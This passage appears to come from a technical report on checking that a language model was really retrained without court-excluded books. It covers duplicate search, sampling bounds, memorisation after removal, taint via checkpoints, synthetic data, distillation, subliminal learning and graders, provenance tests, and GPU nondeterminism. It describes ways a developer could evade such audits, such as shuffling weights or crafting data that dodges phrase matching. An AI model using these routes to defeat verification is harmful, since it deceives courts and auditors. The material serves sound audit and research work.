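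The search can also miss a copied excerpt because it is much shorter than the original work. A web page that is a perfect copy of 1,000 tokens from a 120,000-token novel has a similarity below 0.01 with the whole novel. The verifier therefore has to cut the novel into passages. If these are 1,000 tokens long and don't overlap, a page that straddles two of them equally has a similarity of only 0.33 with each. Starting a new passage every 250 tokens raises the worst case to about 0.78, which the search finds 99.9 per cent of the time. The 200,000 books then produce about 96 million passages, which is still small compared with 15 billion documents.

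For quotations shorter than that, an exact search works better. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* used an index of the whole dataset to find every repeated run of at least 50 tokens. A verifier can use the same kind of index to look up runs from the forbidden books. This search will find a paragraph quoted in a long review but miss a passage with a word changed every 40 tokens, so it complements MinHash but can't replace it.

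Matching on shorter runs of tokens catches more copies but also removes more unrelated text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took up to about 176,000 sequences of 50 tokens each and deleted every stretch of a training set that shared a run of a given length with any of them. Deleting 20-token matches left 99.4 per cent of the data, deleting 10-token matches left 98.4 per cent, and deleting five-token matches left only 69 per cent. Their sequences amounted to fewer than nine million tokens, while the forbidden books contain 24 billion. Deleting everything that shared five tokens with any of those books would probably remove most of the dataset, since phrases like "at the end of the" are in nearly all of them.

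### Translations and paraphrases

A translation shares almost no shingles with the original, and a thorough paraphrase shares few, so a verifier can use embeddings to find them. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers and is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The verifier computes embeddings for the forbidden passages and for those in the dataset, then examines the closest matches.

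Liu and colleagues dismiss this in their conference slides as too expensive for trillions of tokens. That may be true for routine cleaning but is less convincing for a court-ordered retraining. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Running a 100-million-parameter embedding model over the developer's 15 trillion tokens would therefore take roughly 1/2,100 of the computation needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model on them.

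False positives are a more serious obstacle. Two historians who describe the same battle independently will write passages with similar meanings, as will two novelists who use the same stock plot. If the search wrongly flags one document in 10,000, someone has to assess 1.5 million documents, and no simple measurement decides whether a passage is a paraphrase or just on the same subject. Embedding search is therefore most useful for translations, where a bilingual reader can settle the matter quickly, and for sources that are already under suspicion. (Paraphrases written by the old model are a problem for the upstream claim as well.)

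### What a clean sample proves

No search finds everything, so the verifier may also want to inspect a random sample of the remaining documents. Suppose a fraction $p$ of them still contains forbidden text. The chance that a random sample of $n$ documents contains none of it is $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5 per cent when $p \approx 3/n$. If the verifier examines $n$ documents and finds no forbidden text, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fraction of remaining documents containing such text is below about $3/n$.

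In a dataset this large, a clean sample can still leave many forbidden documents undetected. A clean sample of 10,000 documents limits the forbidden share to 0.03 per cent, which is 4.5 million documents out of 15 billion. At 1,000 tokens each, they could hold 4.5 billion tokens, nearly a fifth of the forbidden text. A clean sample of a million documents still allows 45,000, equivalent to 375 complete books. To be 95 per cent sure that no forbidden document remains, the verifier would have to examine 95 per cent of the dataset, so sampling can't prove compliance with a "no bad bytes" rule.

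Random sampling can expose a developer that never removed the books. The forbidden text was 0.16 per cent of the original data, so if it is all still there, 10,000 random positions should hit it about 16 times. The verifier should pick random positions rather than random files. If the developer stored each book as a single file, the books would be only 200,000 of some 15 billion files, and a sample of 10,000 files would probably contain none of them.

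The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises every forbidden passage in the sample. No one could do this from memory for 200,000 books, so in practice the verifier would run each sampled passage through a slower, more thorough search than the one used on the whole dataset. If that search misses one forbidden passage in five, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$.

A verifier can learn more from the same effort by testing the search itself. The verifier makes, say, 300 altered copies of passages from the forbidden books (scans, reformatted editions, excerpts inside other text), hides them in a duplicate of the dataset and asks the developer to run its search. If the search finds all 300, the same arithmetic limits its miss rate to about 1 per cent for copies of those kinds. The test doesn't cover kinds of copy that the verifier didn't think of, but it gives a court a measured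 error rate instead of only the developer's statement that it "removed the books".

### What a model can still reproduce after removal

Removing a text from the training data doesn't always stop a model from producing it. Liu and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The models did so for about 77,000 to 176,000 documents, depending on model size. Liu and colleagues then deleted those 50-token sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch, which is clean retraining on a small scale.

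Without the exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences word for word. They completed about 1 per cent even after the five-token filter, which removed almost a third of the data. For every sequence Liu and colleagues looked up that the models could still complete, they found near-copies in the original data that exact matching had missed, such as a common definition of dyslexia or a template from a family-history website. The sequences that models could still complete after the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case of a model creatively inventing the missing text.

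The 40 per cent figure does not apply directly to novels. Fifty tokens is a couple of sentences, and much of what models memorise at that length is boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which tried to replicate the experiment on another model with a billion parameters, found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and similar standard text. A page from the middle of an obscure novel has far fewer near-copies online than such text, though a much-quoted speech from a famous novel may have thousands.

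Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately prepare data that shares no phrase of a chosen length with a passage but still teaches a model to reproduce it, so phrase matching alone is a weak check on a dishonest developer.

### Near-copies add up

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-copy contributes to memorisation compared with an exact copy. They wrote artificial 100-token passages and added them, along with altered versions, to the training data of four existing models with between one and three billion parameters. They then used a statistical test to predict whether a passage was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model assigned to it. They compared the test's accuracy when altered versions were added with its accuracy after a known number of exact repetitions, and so expressed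 each altered version's contribution as a fraction of an exact copy's.

A version with 10 per cent of its tokens replaced contributed 60 to 65 per cent as much to memorisation as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, a version still contributed 13 to 19 per cent as much. Paraphrases written by other language models contributed 13 to 34 per cent as much, and those that shared more words with the original contributed more. Shilov and colleagues concluded that models memorise mainly the wording rather than the meaning.

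That reassuring conclusion about translations and summaries may not hold for a large model. Shilov and colleagues point out that they used small models and only continued the training of existing ones. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A French edition left in the data may therefore matter more for a model with 70 billion parameters than the small experiments suggest.

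Ordinary cleaning leaves many near-copies behind. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had removed documents with a similarity above 0.8, measured on 13-token shingles, and had discarded almost half of the original data in the process. For passages that still had 1,000 exact copies, the researchers estimated an average of 3,000 more versions with about a tenth of the text edited, and more than 20,000 with about half edited. They chose passages that were repeated very often, so most pages of most novels would have far fewer near-copies.

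### Reading the output of the new model

If the replacement model completes a paragraph from one of the excluded novels word for word, that does not prove the developer broke the order, because the model could have learned the paragraph from reviews and quotations that the order allowed. This explanation becomes less plausible as the text gets longer, and it would be very hard to accept if the model recited a whole chapter of a little-known book.

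The verifier can search the committed dataset for that paragraph and near-copies of it. If the search finds any, the parties can argue about whether the order covers them. If it finds none and the paragraph is too distinctive for the model to have produced by chance, the verifier has reason to doubt the production claim, because the developer may have trained on something that isn't in the manifest.

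The developer can't infer much from a model's failure to recite a novel either, because models memorise only part of what they train on. Even a developer that has removed every copy of a novel will have trained on pages that quote it, summarise it or imitate its style. No developer could therefore prove that a book had no influence on a model trained on the web. It could prove something narrower if the order specified the works, the minimum length of a forbidden passage, the similarity above which a document counts as a copy, and the share of planted copies that the search has to find.

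## How can tainted data return through old checkpoints, synthetic data and distillation?

A developer could train the new model to imitate the old one, and searches of its committed dataset would still find no forbidden data. Suppose it collects 15 trillion tokens of web text that include nothing from the 200,000 forbidden books. It runs the old model, which learned from those books, over all of this text and records the probabilities the model gives for each next token. It then trains the new model to match those probabilities. Every hash in the manifest belongs to a lawful web page, because the manifest lists only documents and not the probabilities used as training targets.

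Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It is one of several ways tainted data can influence a model even when the manifest is clean. The upstream claim, that nothing before the run was tainted, has to cover them all.

### Reusing the old weights

The simplest shortcut is to continue from an old checkpoint. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a verifier may not be able to detect this from the new model's answers. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they trained both models on some Korean, the formerly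 bilingual one relearned the language much faster. A third model, which imitated the English-only one but started from random weights, had no such advantage.

So the old weights kept something that didn't show in the outputs. But Korean made up half of the original data and the forbidden books only 0.16 per cent, so the books' trace would be much fainter. The experiment doesn't show how long it would last.

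Developers also merge models by averaging their weights:

$w = (1-\lambda)\, w_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, w_{\text{old}}$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a tenth of every weight comes from the old model. Lee and colleagues provide indirect evidence of what this might carry over. They took a model they had trained to suppress a skill, shrank its weights, mixed in random noise and then trained it further to repair the damage. The skill came back faster when they kept more of the old weights.

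### Text written by the old model

The developer might instead start from random weights but have the old model write 300 billion tokens of training text, 2 per cent of the new dataset. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so writing this text would take about 1/150 as much computation as the training run and would barely show in the developer's computing bills. The manifest would list the text in the same way as the rest of the dataset.

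Some of that text could be training data repeated word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then gave it the first 50 tokens of each and had it write the rest. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the results. The student could then reproduce the next 50 tokens of about 0.07 per cent of the original passages exactly, although this training had shown it only the teacher's versions of those tokens. Most of these passages were easy to memorise, and a comparison model of the same size memorised them too when trained on the originals. But 50 of the passages the student reproduced had been memorised by the teacher and not by the comparison model.

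Borkar and colleagues prompted the teacher with the openings of real texts, which makes recitation more likely. A developer who asked the old model for maths exercises would get much less recited text. Recited passages are also fairly easy to catch, because a near-duplicate search of the synthetic text can find them.

Fainter influence is harder to detect. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues trained a model on film reviews or news articles and had it write new ones. They then tried to work out, from the new text alone, which records the model had trained on. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a test scores a random training record above a random outside one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Their tests reached 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. A record planted in the training data had to occur eight times as often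 to be as detectable from the new text as from the model itself. Very unusual records strongly affected the model but seldom showed up in the text it wrote.

### Distillation and the offer to unlearn first

A teacher's probabilities contain more information than its text because they also cover words it didn't choose, but they don't necessarily pass on more memorised passages. When Borkar and colleagues trained a student on the probabilities, it memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the comparison model had not. However, this student trained on the same passages as its teacher, so the result is weak evidence about a student whose own data is clean.

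Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, came closer to that case. They split 11,000 written instructions and answers into two non-overlapping halves, trained the teacher on one and used the other for distillation. Tests on the student alone detected the teacher's records with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method, so information about data the student had never received had passed through the teacher. The signal was too weak to prove much about any one record. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of outside records, the tests flagged on average only about 7 per cent of the teacher's records in the largest GPT-2 students. The teachers had also trained intensively on just 5,500 records, and a single book among 15 trillion tokens would leave a much weaker signal.

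On-policy distillation, a variant in which the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, has the same weakness. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) found that the finished student can reveal which records the teacher received.

A developer who wants to avoid a full retraining may offer to make the old model "unlearn" the books and then distil it into a new one. Lee and colleagues tested this on their bilingual model. After unlearning alone, the model regained its Korean with a little training. But when they distilled the unlearned model into one with random weights, the new model relearned Korean far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. Another version, which started from a partly randomised copy of the old weights, resisted relearning as well as a fully retrained model, with 60 to 80 per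 cent of the computation.

That may be enough for a court that wants a capability removed, but not for one that wants the data's contribution removed. Lee and colleagues distinguish their goal from unlearning in the privacy sense, where the result should match a model trained only on the permitted data. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) explains the difference for image-style classifiers, which choose among fixed categories. Blocking a teacher model's forbidden categories removes them from its answers, but the relative probabilities it gives the permitted ones still reflect the deleted data. Similarly, an old model that refuses to quote the novels would still write and rank words like a model trained on them.

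Full distillation is harder to hide than synthetic text because running the old model over all 15 trillion tokens adds about a third to the training run's computation.

### Subliminal learning

Models can also pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to those traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student often ended up naming owls as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only if teacher and student shared a base model.

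Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues, argued that it depends on LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. In their tests the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues repeated the work in November with a learning rate tuned for each size of add-on. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87 per cent of the time, and a student with all its weights trained did so 3 per cent of the time. But more data strengthened the effect, and full training needed orders of magnitude more data than a small add-on did to produce it. A commercial training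 run adjusts every weight, which weakens the effect, but it also uses an enormous amount of data.

The starting point probably matters more. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, and looked for the internal pattern that represents each of ten traits. A pattern taken from one model was more helpful for predicting trait-influenced text from that model than from the other. Feng and colleagues did get traits to pass between different base models, but only weakly. The risk is therefore likely to be limited if a developer really starts from fresh random weights, but it remains if the developer starts from an old checkpoint. None of these experiments transmitted the text of a book, which is much more complex than a trait such as a fondness for owls.

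A verifier can look for hidden traits in a suspicious batch of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a program that searches for the instruction that best explains a dataset. Given only number lists, the program found an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with seven for the best competing method. It works because a short instruction caused the trait, but what a model absorbs from 24 billion tokens of fiction may have no short description.

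### Graders and filters

The old model can influence the new one even if it generated none of the new model's training data. After the main training, developers commonly train the new model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. A reward model is usually a language model adapted to give scores, so a developer might well build one from an old checkpoint.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a grader can convey. A neutral student model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A copy of the same model, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge and picked the lists that this instruction made most likely. Training on the judge's choices raised the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices lowered it, even though each choice conveyed only one bit and the student had written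 all the text itself. The effect varied considerably between animals.

Filters raise a similar problem. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, took existing collections of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and changed nothing except which pairs they kept. For a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, they computed how much more likely an instruction $s$ would make it:

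$\Delta = \log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p]$

They kept the pairs in which the preferred answer scored highest relative to the rejected one. With $s$ set to "answer in Spanish", training on a subset containing no Spanish produced a model that answered in Spanish. Each example correlates only slightly with the instruction, but thousands of these correlations in the same direction add up. The effect carried over to models from other families, so starting over with a new model wouldn't necessarily block it.

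Those researchers selected their data to produce a particular effect, which an ordinary quality filter isn't designed to do. But if the hypothetical developer trained its filter on the pirated novels as examples of good writing, the filter would favour web pages that resemble them. The dataset would contain only lawful pages, but the forbidden books would have influenced the proportions of different kinds of pages in it.

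### Tokenizers and settings

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers are built by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what was common in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used published merge lists to estimate that 39 per cent of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60 per cent of the sample for GPT-3.5's was code.

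A tokenizer therefore preserves the broad proportions of its training sample, but books that made up 0.16 per cent of the sample would affect the order only where two pairs were nearly tied. Training a new tokenizer costs very little compared with training the model, so the developer has no good reason to keep the old one. A new token list also makes an old checkpoint awkward to reuse, because parts of the model correspond to particular tokens.

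Settings carry even less information. Twenty of them, stored at 16 bits each, take up 40 bytes. But finding them may have cost the developer millions of dollars, so a rule about unfair advantage might cover them even though a rule about content would not.

### Adobe Firefly

A developer can also take in another model's output through a supplier, under a label that is accurate but incomplete. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as "commercially safe" because the company had trained it mainly on licensed pictures from its own library, Adobe Stock. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that the training data also included images made with rival generators, including Midjourney, whose makers had scraped pictures from across the internet. The evidence included statements in Adobe's Discord group, according to The Decoder's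 *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

Adobe replied that AI-made pictures were "a very small subset" of submissions and were moderated like the rest, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'*. Moderators can check what a picture shows, but not what data its generator was trained on. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), the copyright scholar Rebecca Tushnet said the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, but did undermine its claim to be different from its competitors. Adobe was under no order to exclude data, but a developer under such an order would need to know whether it covers small, indirect contributions like this one.

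### Three rules for tracing taint

Suppose the hypothetical developer starts its new model from random weights and trains it on web pages with no forbidden text, but takes four shortcuts. It adds 300 billion tokens written by the old model, grades answers with a reward model built from an old checkpoint, selects web pages with a filter trained on the pirated books, and keeps the old tokenizer. The lineage looks like this:

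```
forbidden books --> old model --> synthetic text (2%) --> NEW MODEL
forbidden books --> old model --> reward model ---------> NEW MODEL
forbidden books --> filter -----> web pages (98%) ------> NEW MODEL
forbidden books --> tokenizer --------------------------> NEW MODEL
```

Under an "any contribution" rule, anything made with the help of something tainted is itself tainted, so the new model fails for four separate reasons.

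A "substantial contribution" rule needs a measure and a threshold. One version calls a model tainted if

$\sum_u s_u t_u > \theta$

where $s_u$ is the share of training targets that came from source $u$, $t_u$ is 1 if that source is tainted and 0 if not, and $\theta$ is the threshold, here 5 per cent. The old model counts as fully tainted because the court has banned it. The synthetic text contributes 2 per cent, and the filter, the tokenizer and the reward model contribute nothing because they wrote none of the text. The new model passes.

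Under a "recoverable content" rule, the test is whether anybody can extract a forbidden passage of a certain length from the finished model, regardless of which data and earlier models it was derived from.

| How the developer built the new model | Any contribution | Substantial contribution | Recoverable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shortcuts, no forbidden passage recoverable | Tainted | Clean | Clean |
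| Four shortcuts, and the model repeats a chapter that the old model recited | Tainted | Clean | Tainted |
| Full distillation, no forbidden passage recoverable | Tainted | Tainted | Clean |

The any-contribution rule is closest to the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording. It requires no measurement, and it has no threshold that a developer could claim to fall below. Its weakness is that it covers contributions no matter how indirect they are. Customers of the old model have presumably been posting its answers online for years, so a fresh crawl of the web would contain some of them, and nobody can reliably pick them out. Read literally, the rule would forbid the developer from training on the recent web.

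A substantial-contribution rule fits better with Wilf-Townsend's argument that the remedy should reflect how much the unlawful data was worth. But counting tokens is a poor measure of worth, because the filter in the example scores zero even though it influenced the choice of 98 per cent of the training text. A fairer measure would compare the model with one trained without the filter, but that would require another training run. Also, if the rule counted the old model as only 0.16 per cent tainted, in line with its share of forbidden text, both full distillation and the old model itself would pass.

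The recoverable-content rule is about whether the model can reproduce the book, which may be what an author cares about most. A verifier can also test this without trusting the developer's records. But failing to extract the text proves little, since Lee and colleagues' bilingual model seemed to have lost its Korean until someone trained it again. The rule would also let the developer keep any general improvement from the books, and it could penalise an honest developer whose model learned a famous passage from lawful quotations.

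No US court appears to have had to choose between these rules. The most workable order would probably apply the any-contribution rule only to initial weights, training text, distillation targets, reward models and filters. It would exempt settings, and also any text from the old model that strangers had posted online, unless the developer sought that text out. The order could also cover the tokenizer, because replacing it takes little work.

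### Testing two models for common descent

A verifier who suspects that the developer reused a checkpoint can compare the new model's weights with the old ones. A language model contains many thousands of small units in an arbitrary order, since swapping two units along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 500 of one doesn't especially resemble unit 500 of the other. But if one model was trained starting from the other's weights, many of its units will still match the units in the same positions in the other model.

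The verifier can measure how similar the two models are at matching positions, then shuffle one model's units at random and measure again. If the original arrangement scores higher than all 999 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.001, meaning independent models would match this strongly about once in a thousand comparisons. A dishonest developer could shuffle the units before handing over the model, so the verifier also needs a test that first works out which units correspond.

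*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proposes tests of both kinds and checks them for false alarms on two models trained for the study. The models had the same training data and method, and differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the data. The tests did not wrongly identify them as related at any of four points between 100 million and 18 billion training tokens.

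That result protects honest developers, whose new model will share most of its data and design with the old one. But the tests detect only inherited weights, not shared data. If the developer started from fresh weights and secretly trained on all 200,000 books again, the tests would correctly show that the two models were independent. A verifier who could confirm that the run began from random weights would have less need for these tests.

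The tests also require a copy of the old weights, which a developer would have to destroy under a deletion order like Everalbum's. A court that expects a dispute about whether the new model was derived from the old one should have someone keep the old weights under seal until the verifier has finished.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to test whether a new model descends from an old training run without seeing the new model's weights. Language models tend to memorize what they saw late in training better than what they saw early. If the old run used a random order, an unrelated model should not tend to predict the later documents better than the earlier ones. A clear correlation with that order is therefore evidence that the new model, or a piece of text, depends on the old run.

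The method also works on text, so a verifier could apply it to a batch of training documents that the developer has labelled as human writing. The method requires the old run's training data and the order in which the run used it, both of which the developer holds. It is expensive because it also requires either a large amount of text or a set of specially retrained models.

Neither method is likely to catch a careful developer that reused only the old model's outputs. The student's weights start from their own random values, so comparing the weights finds nothing. Some trace of the old training order might reach the student through the old model's outputs, but a small share of synthetic text would probably leave too little to measure. The verifier therefore depends on records of what the old model did after the court's order: the logs of the servers that ran it, the accounts that sent it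 requests, and the sworn evidence of employees who had access.

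## Why does repeating a training run not give the same model?

The most direct way to test the production claim, that the listed data and nothing else produced the weights, is to train the model again. The developer hands over the committed dataset, the training program, the settings and the random seed. The verifier runs the program and hashes the resulting weights, and a match with the developer's hash would prove the claim. But the two hashes would almost certainly differ even if the developer was honest, because an ordinary training run doesn't produce exactly the same bits twice.

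### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. To compute $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 again and rounds to 100 again. To compute $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$, it gets 0.8, adds it to 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. The machine applies the same rounding rule both times, but the answers differ because the additions are grouped differently.

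Real formats work in binary but behave the same way. Bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps the equivalent of two to three decimal digits, and the 32-bit format fp32 keeps about seven. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in fp32. Adding a millionth to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives zero, while doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, a millionth.

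### Where two runs part ways

Training consists largely of long sums, and a GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads. The attention layers, which relate each token to others in the text, are a particular problem because many parts of the chip compute contributions to the same gradient. The fastest code adds each contribution to the total as soon as it is ready. The order of these additions depends on tiny delays, so the total can vary between runs on the same machine.

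The order also depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software libraries contain many kernels for multiplying matrices, and these divide up the sums differently. Some training software times several candidates and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three NVIDIA GPUs (an A100, an L40S and an H100). The search selected the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated it on one device, the choice changed for one shape in nine, because candidates with nearly equal times changed rank.

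Cooper and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's own library on seven multiplications, and none gave identical bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99 per cent of the output numbers differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Their study concerned running models, but training uses the same operation. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a driver update can also change the bits, because the driver sometimes does the last stage of compilation when the program loads.

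Another difference comes from calculations of the form $a \times b + c$. Some instructions multiply, round, add and round again, while a fused multiply-add rounds only once, at the end. With three significant digits, $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$ gives 0 by the first method, because 1.0201 rounds to 1.02, and 0.0001 by the second. Which instruction a program uses depends on the compiler and the hardware.

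The circuits that multiply matrices also differ between GPU models. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied two short lists of numbers whose products should add up to 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

A seed doesn't guarantee the same random numbers on different types of GPU either. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, generated lists of random numbers on several GPU types from the same seed. The lists were identical up to a length of 40,960. At a length of 40,961 an older GPU produced different numbers, and at 69,633 another did. This matters for models trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero at every step. A simple precaution for the initial weights is to save them as the first checkpoint instead of relying on the seed to recreate them.

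The order of the training text often depends on the number of GPUs. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional data loader, the program that feeds text to the GPUs, gives a consistent order only while the number of workers stays the same. If the verifier has 500 GPUs and the developer had 4,000, the same script and seed could put different documents in every batch.

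After each batch, the GPUs combine their gradients, which requires more addition. In NVIDIA's communication software, the order of addition depends on how many GPUs there are and how they are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device, the result matched the cluster's to about one part in 100 billion, but not to the last bit.

Long runs also get interrupted. A machine fails, or the model's error suddenly jumps, and engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes such rollbacks, which didn't stop the jumps from recurring. Engineers may then skip some batches, change a setting or continue with fewer GPUs. The original script contains none of these decisions, so a verifier needs a log of every intervention. The developer must also have saved the data loader's exact position and the optimizer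 state (the running averages of past gradients that the training program keeps alongside the weights).

### How tiny differences grow

A discrepancy of a few millionths would hardly matter if it stayed that size. But each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the weights of two runs before step $t$, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the new rounding difference that arises in that step. With the simple update rule, where $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $B_t$ the batch, the next difference is

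$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\,[\,g(w_t + \delta_t, B_t) - g(w_t, B_t)\,] + \epsilon_t$

The term in brackets is the change in the gradient caused by the existing difference between the two runs. It can shrink or enlarge that difference, and rounding keeps adding new ones. Over many steps, the runs diverge.

Srivastava and colleagues compared pairs of models by treating each model's weights as a long list of numbers and computing the straight-line distance between the two lists. Averaged over ten pairs, the distance was 1.1 between models trained on different types of GPU and 133.2 between models trained on the same data in a different order. The models' outputs differed by 0.26 in the first case and 5.3 in the second.

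A verifier who reproduces the batch order therefore removes most of the divergence, but far too much remains for the hashes to match. These models were small, with at most 117 million parameters. Rounding differences have much longer to grow in a run of a million steps, so the gap between GPU types would probably be wider for the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model.

Two such models may be equally accurate overall and still give different answers to particular questions. Similar test scores therefore don't show that a repeat used the same data. The developer's old model and its replacement might also have similar scores, since 99.84 per cent of their training text is the same.

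### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives exactly the same result each time it runs on the same machine and software. A bitwise reproducible computation also gives that result on different kinds of hardware, such as two models of GPU or a GPU and a CPU.

PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode that replaces unpredictable operations with predictable ones and reports an error where it has no replacement. Yang and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Srivastava and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same software, seed and deterministic settings were identical on one type of GPU but differed across three types.

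Determinism slows training down because some parts of the chip have to wait so that numbers are added in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic version of a popular attention program was up to 37.9 per cent slower in the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients. They made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging the order of work. They expect determinism to slow most other operations only slightly, so the slowdown of a whole run would be smaller.

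Size alone doesn't prevent a training run from being repeated exactly. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek made its whole V4 training system deterministic, partly by replacing NVIDIA's matrix library with its own. DeepSeek trained the largest V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as in the hypothetical run.

Later training stages such as reinforcement learning need extra care because the model learns from scores on answers it writes, so one different token changes the training data. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that a model's token probabilities shifted when other prompts shared the GPU, on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The shifts were largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where the next token is least certain. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes kernels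 that removed this variation but reduced speed by about 61.5 per cent. Another team lowered the reduction to about 34 per cent and extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

A developer under a court order hasn't yet carried out the replacement run, so it could train deterministically from the start and record the exact GPU model, drivers and software versions. The verifier would then need access to the same equipment. That is realistic for a check within a year or so, but much less so for a dispute in the 2040s, when those GPUs may no longer be in use.

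### Matching results on different hardware

If the verifier has different GPUs, the developer can record how it rounded during training. Srivastava and colleagues had the developer compute in a 64-bit format and round to 32 bits after every layer, which removes most of the small discrepancies. A discrepancy remains when the two machines' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In the three-digit example, the developer might get 100.499 and round down to 100, while the verifier gets 100.501 and rounds up to 101. The developer therefore logs the rounding direction whenever a value is close to a boundary, and the verifier rounds the same way.

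This method produced exactly the same weights on every pairing of three GPU types, both when training a 23-million-parameter image classifier from scratch and when fine-tuning the 117-million-parameter language model GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

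The trainer can't tell in advance which values those will be, so it has to keep an entry for every value. For GPT-2, the compressed log took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a log for 15 trillion tokens would fill nearly 600 petabytes, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need a larger log because it produces far more values per token than GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many machines to future work.

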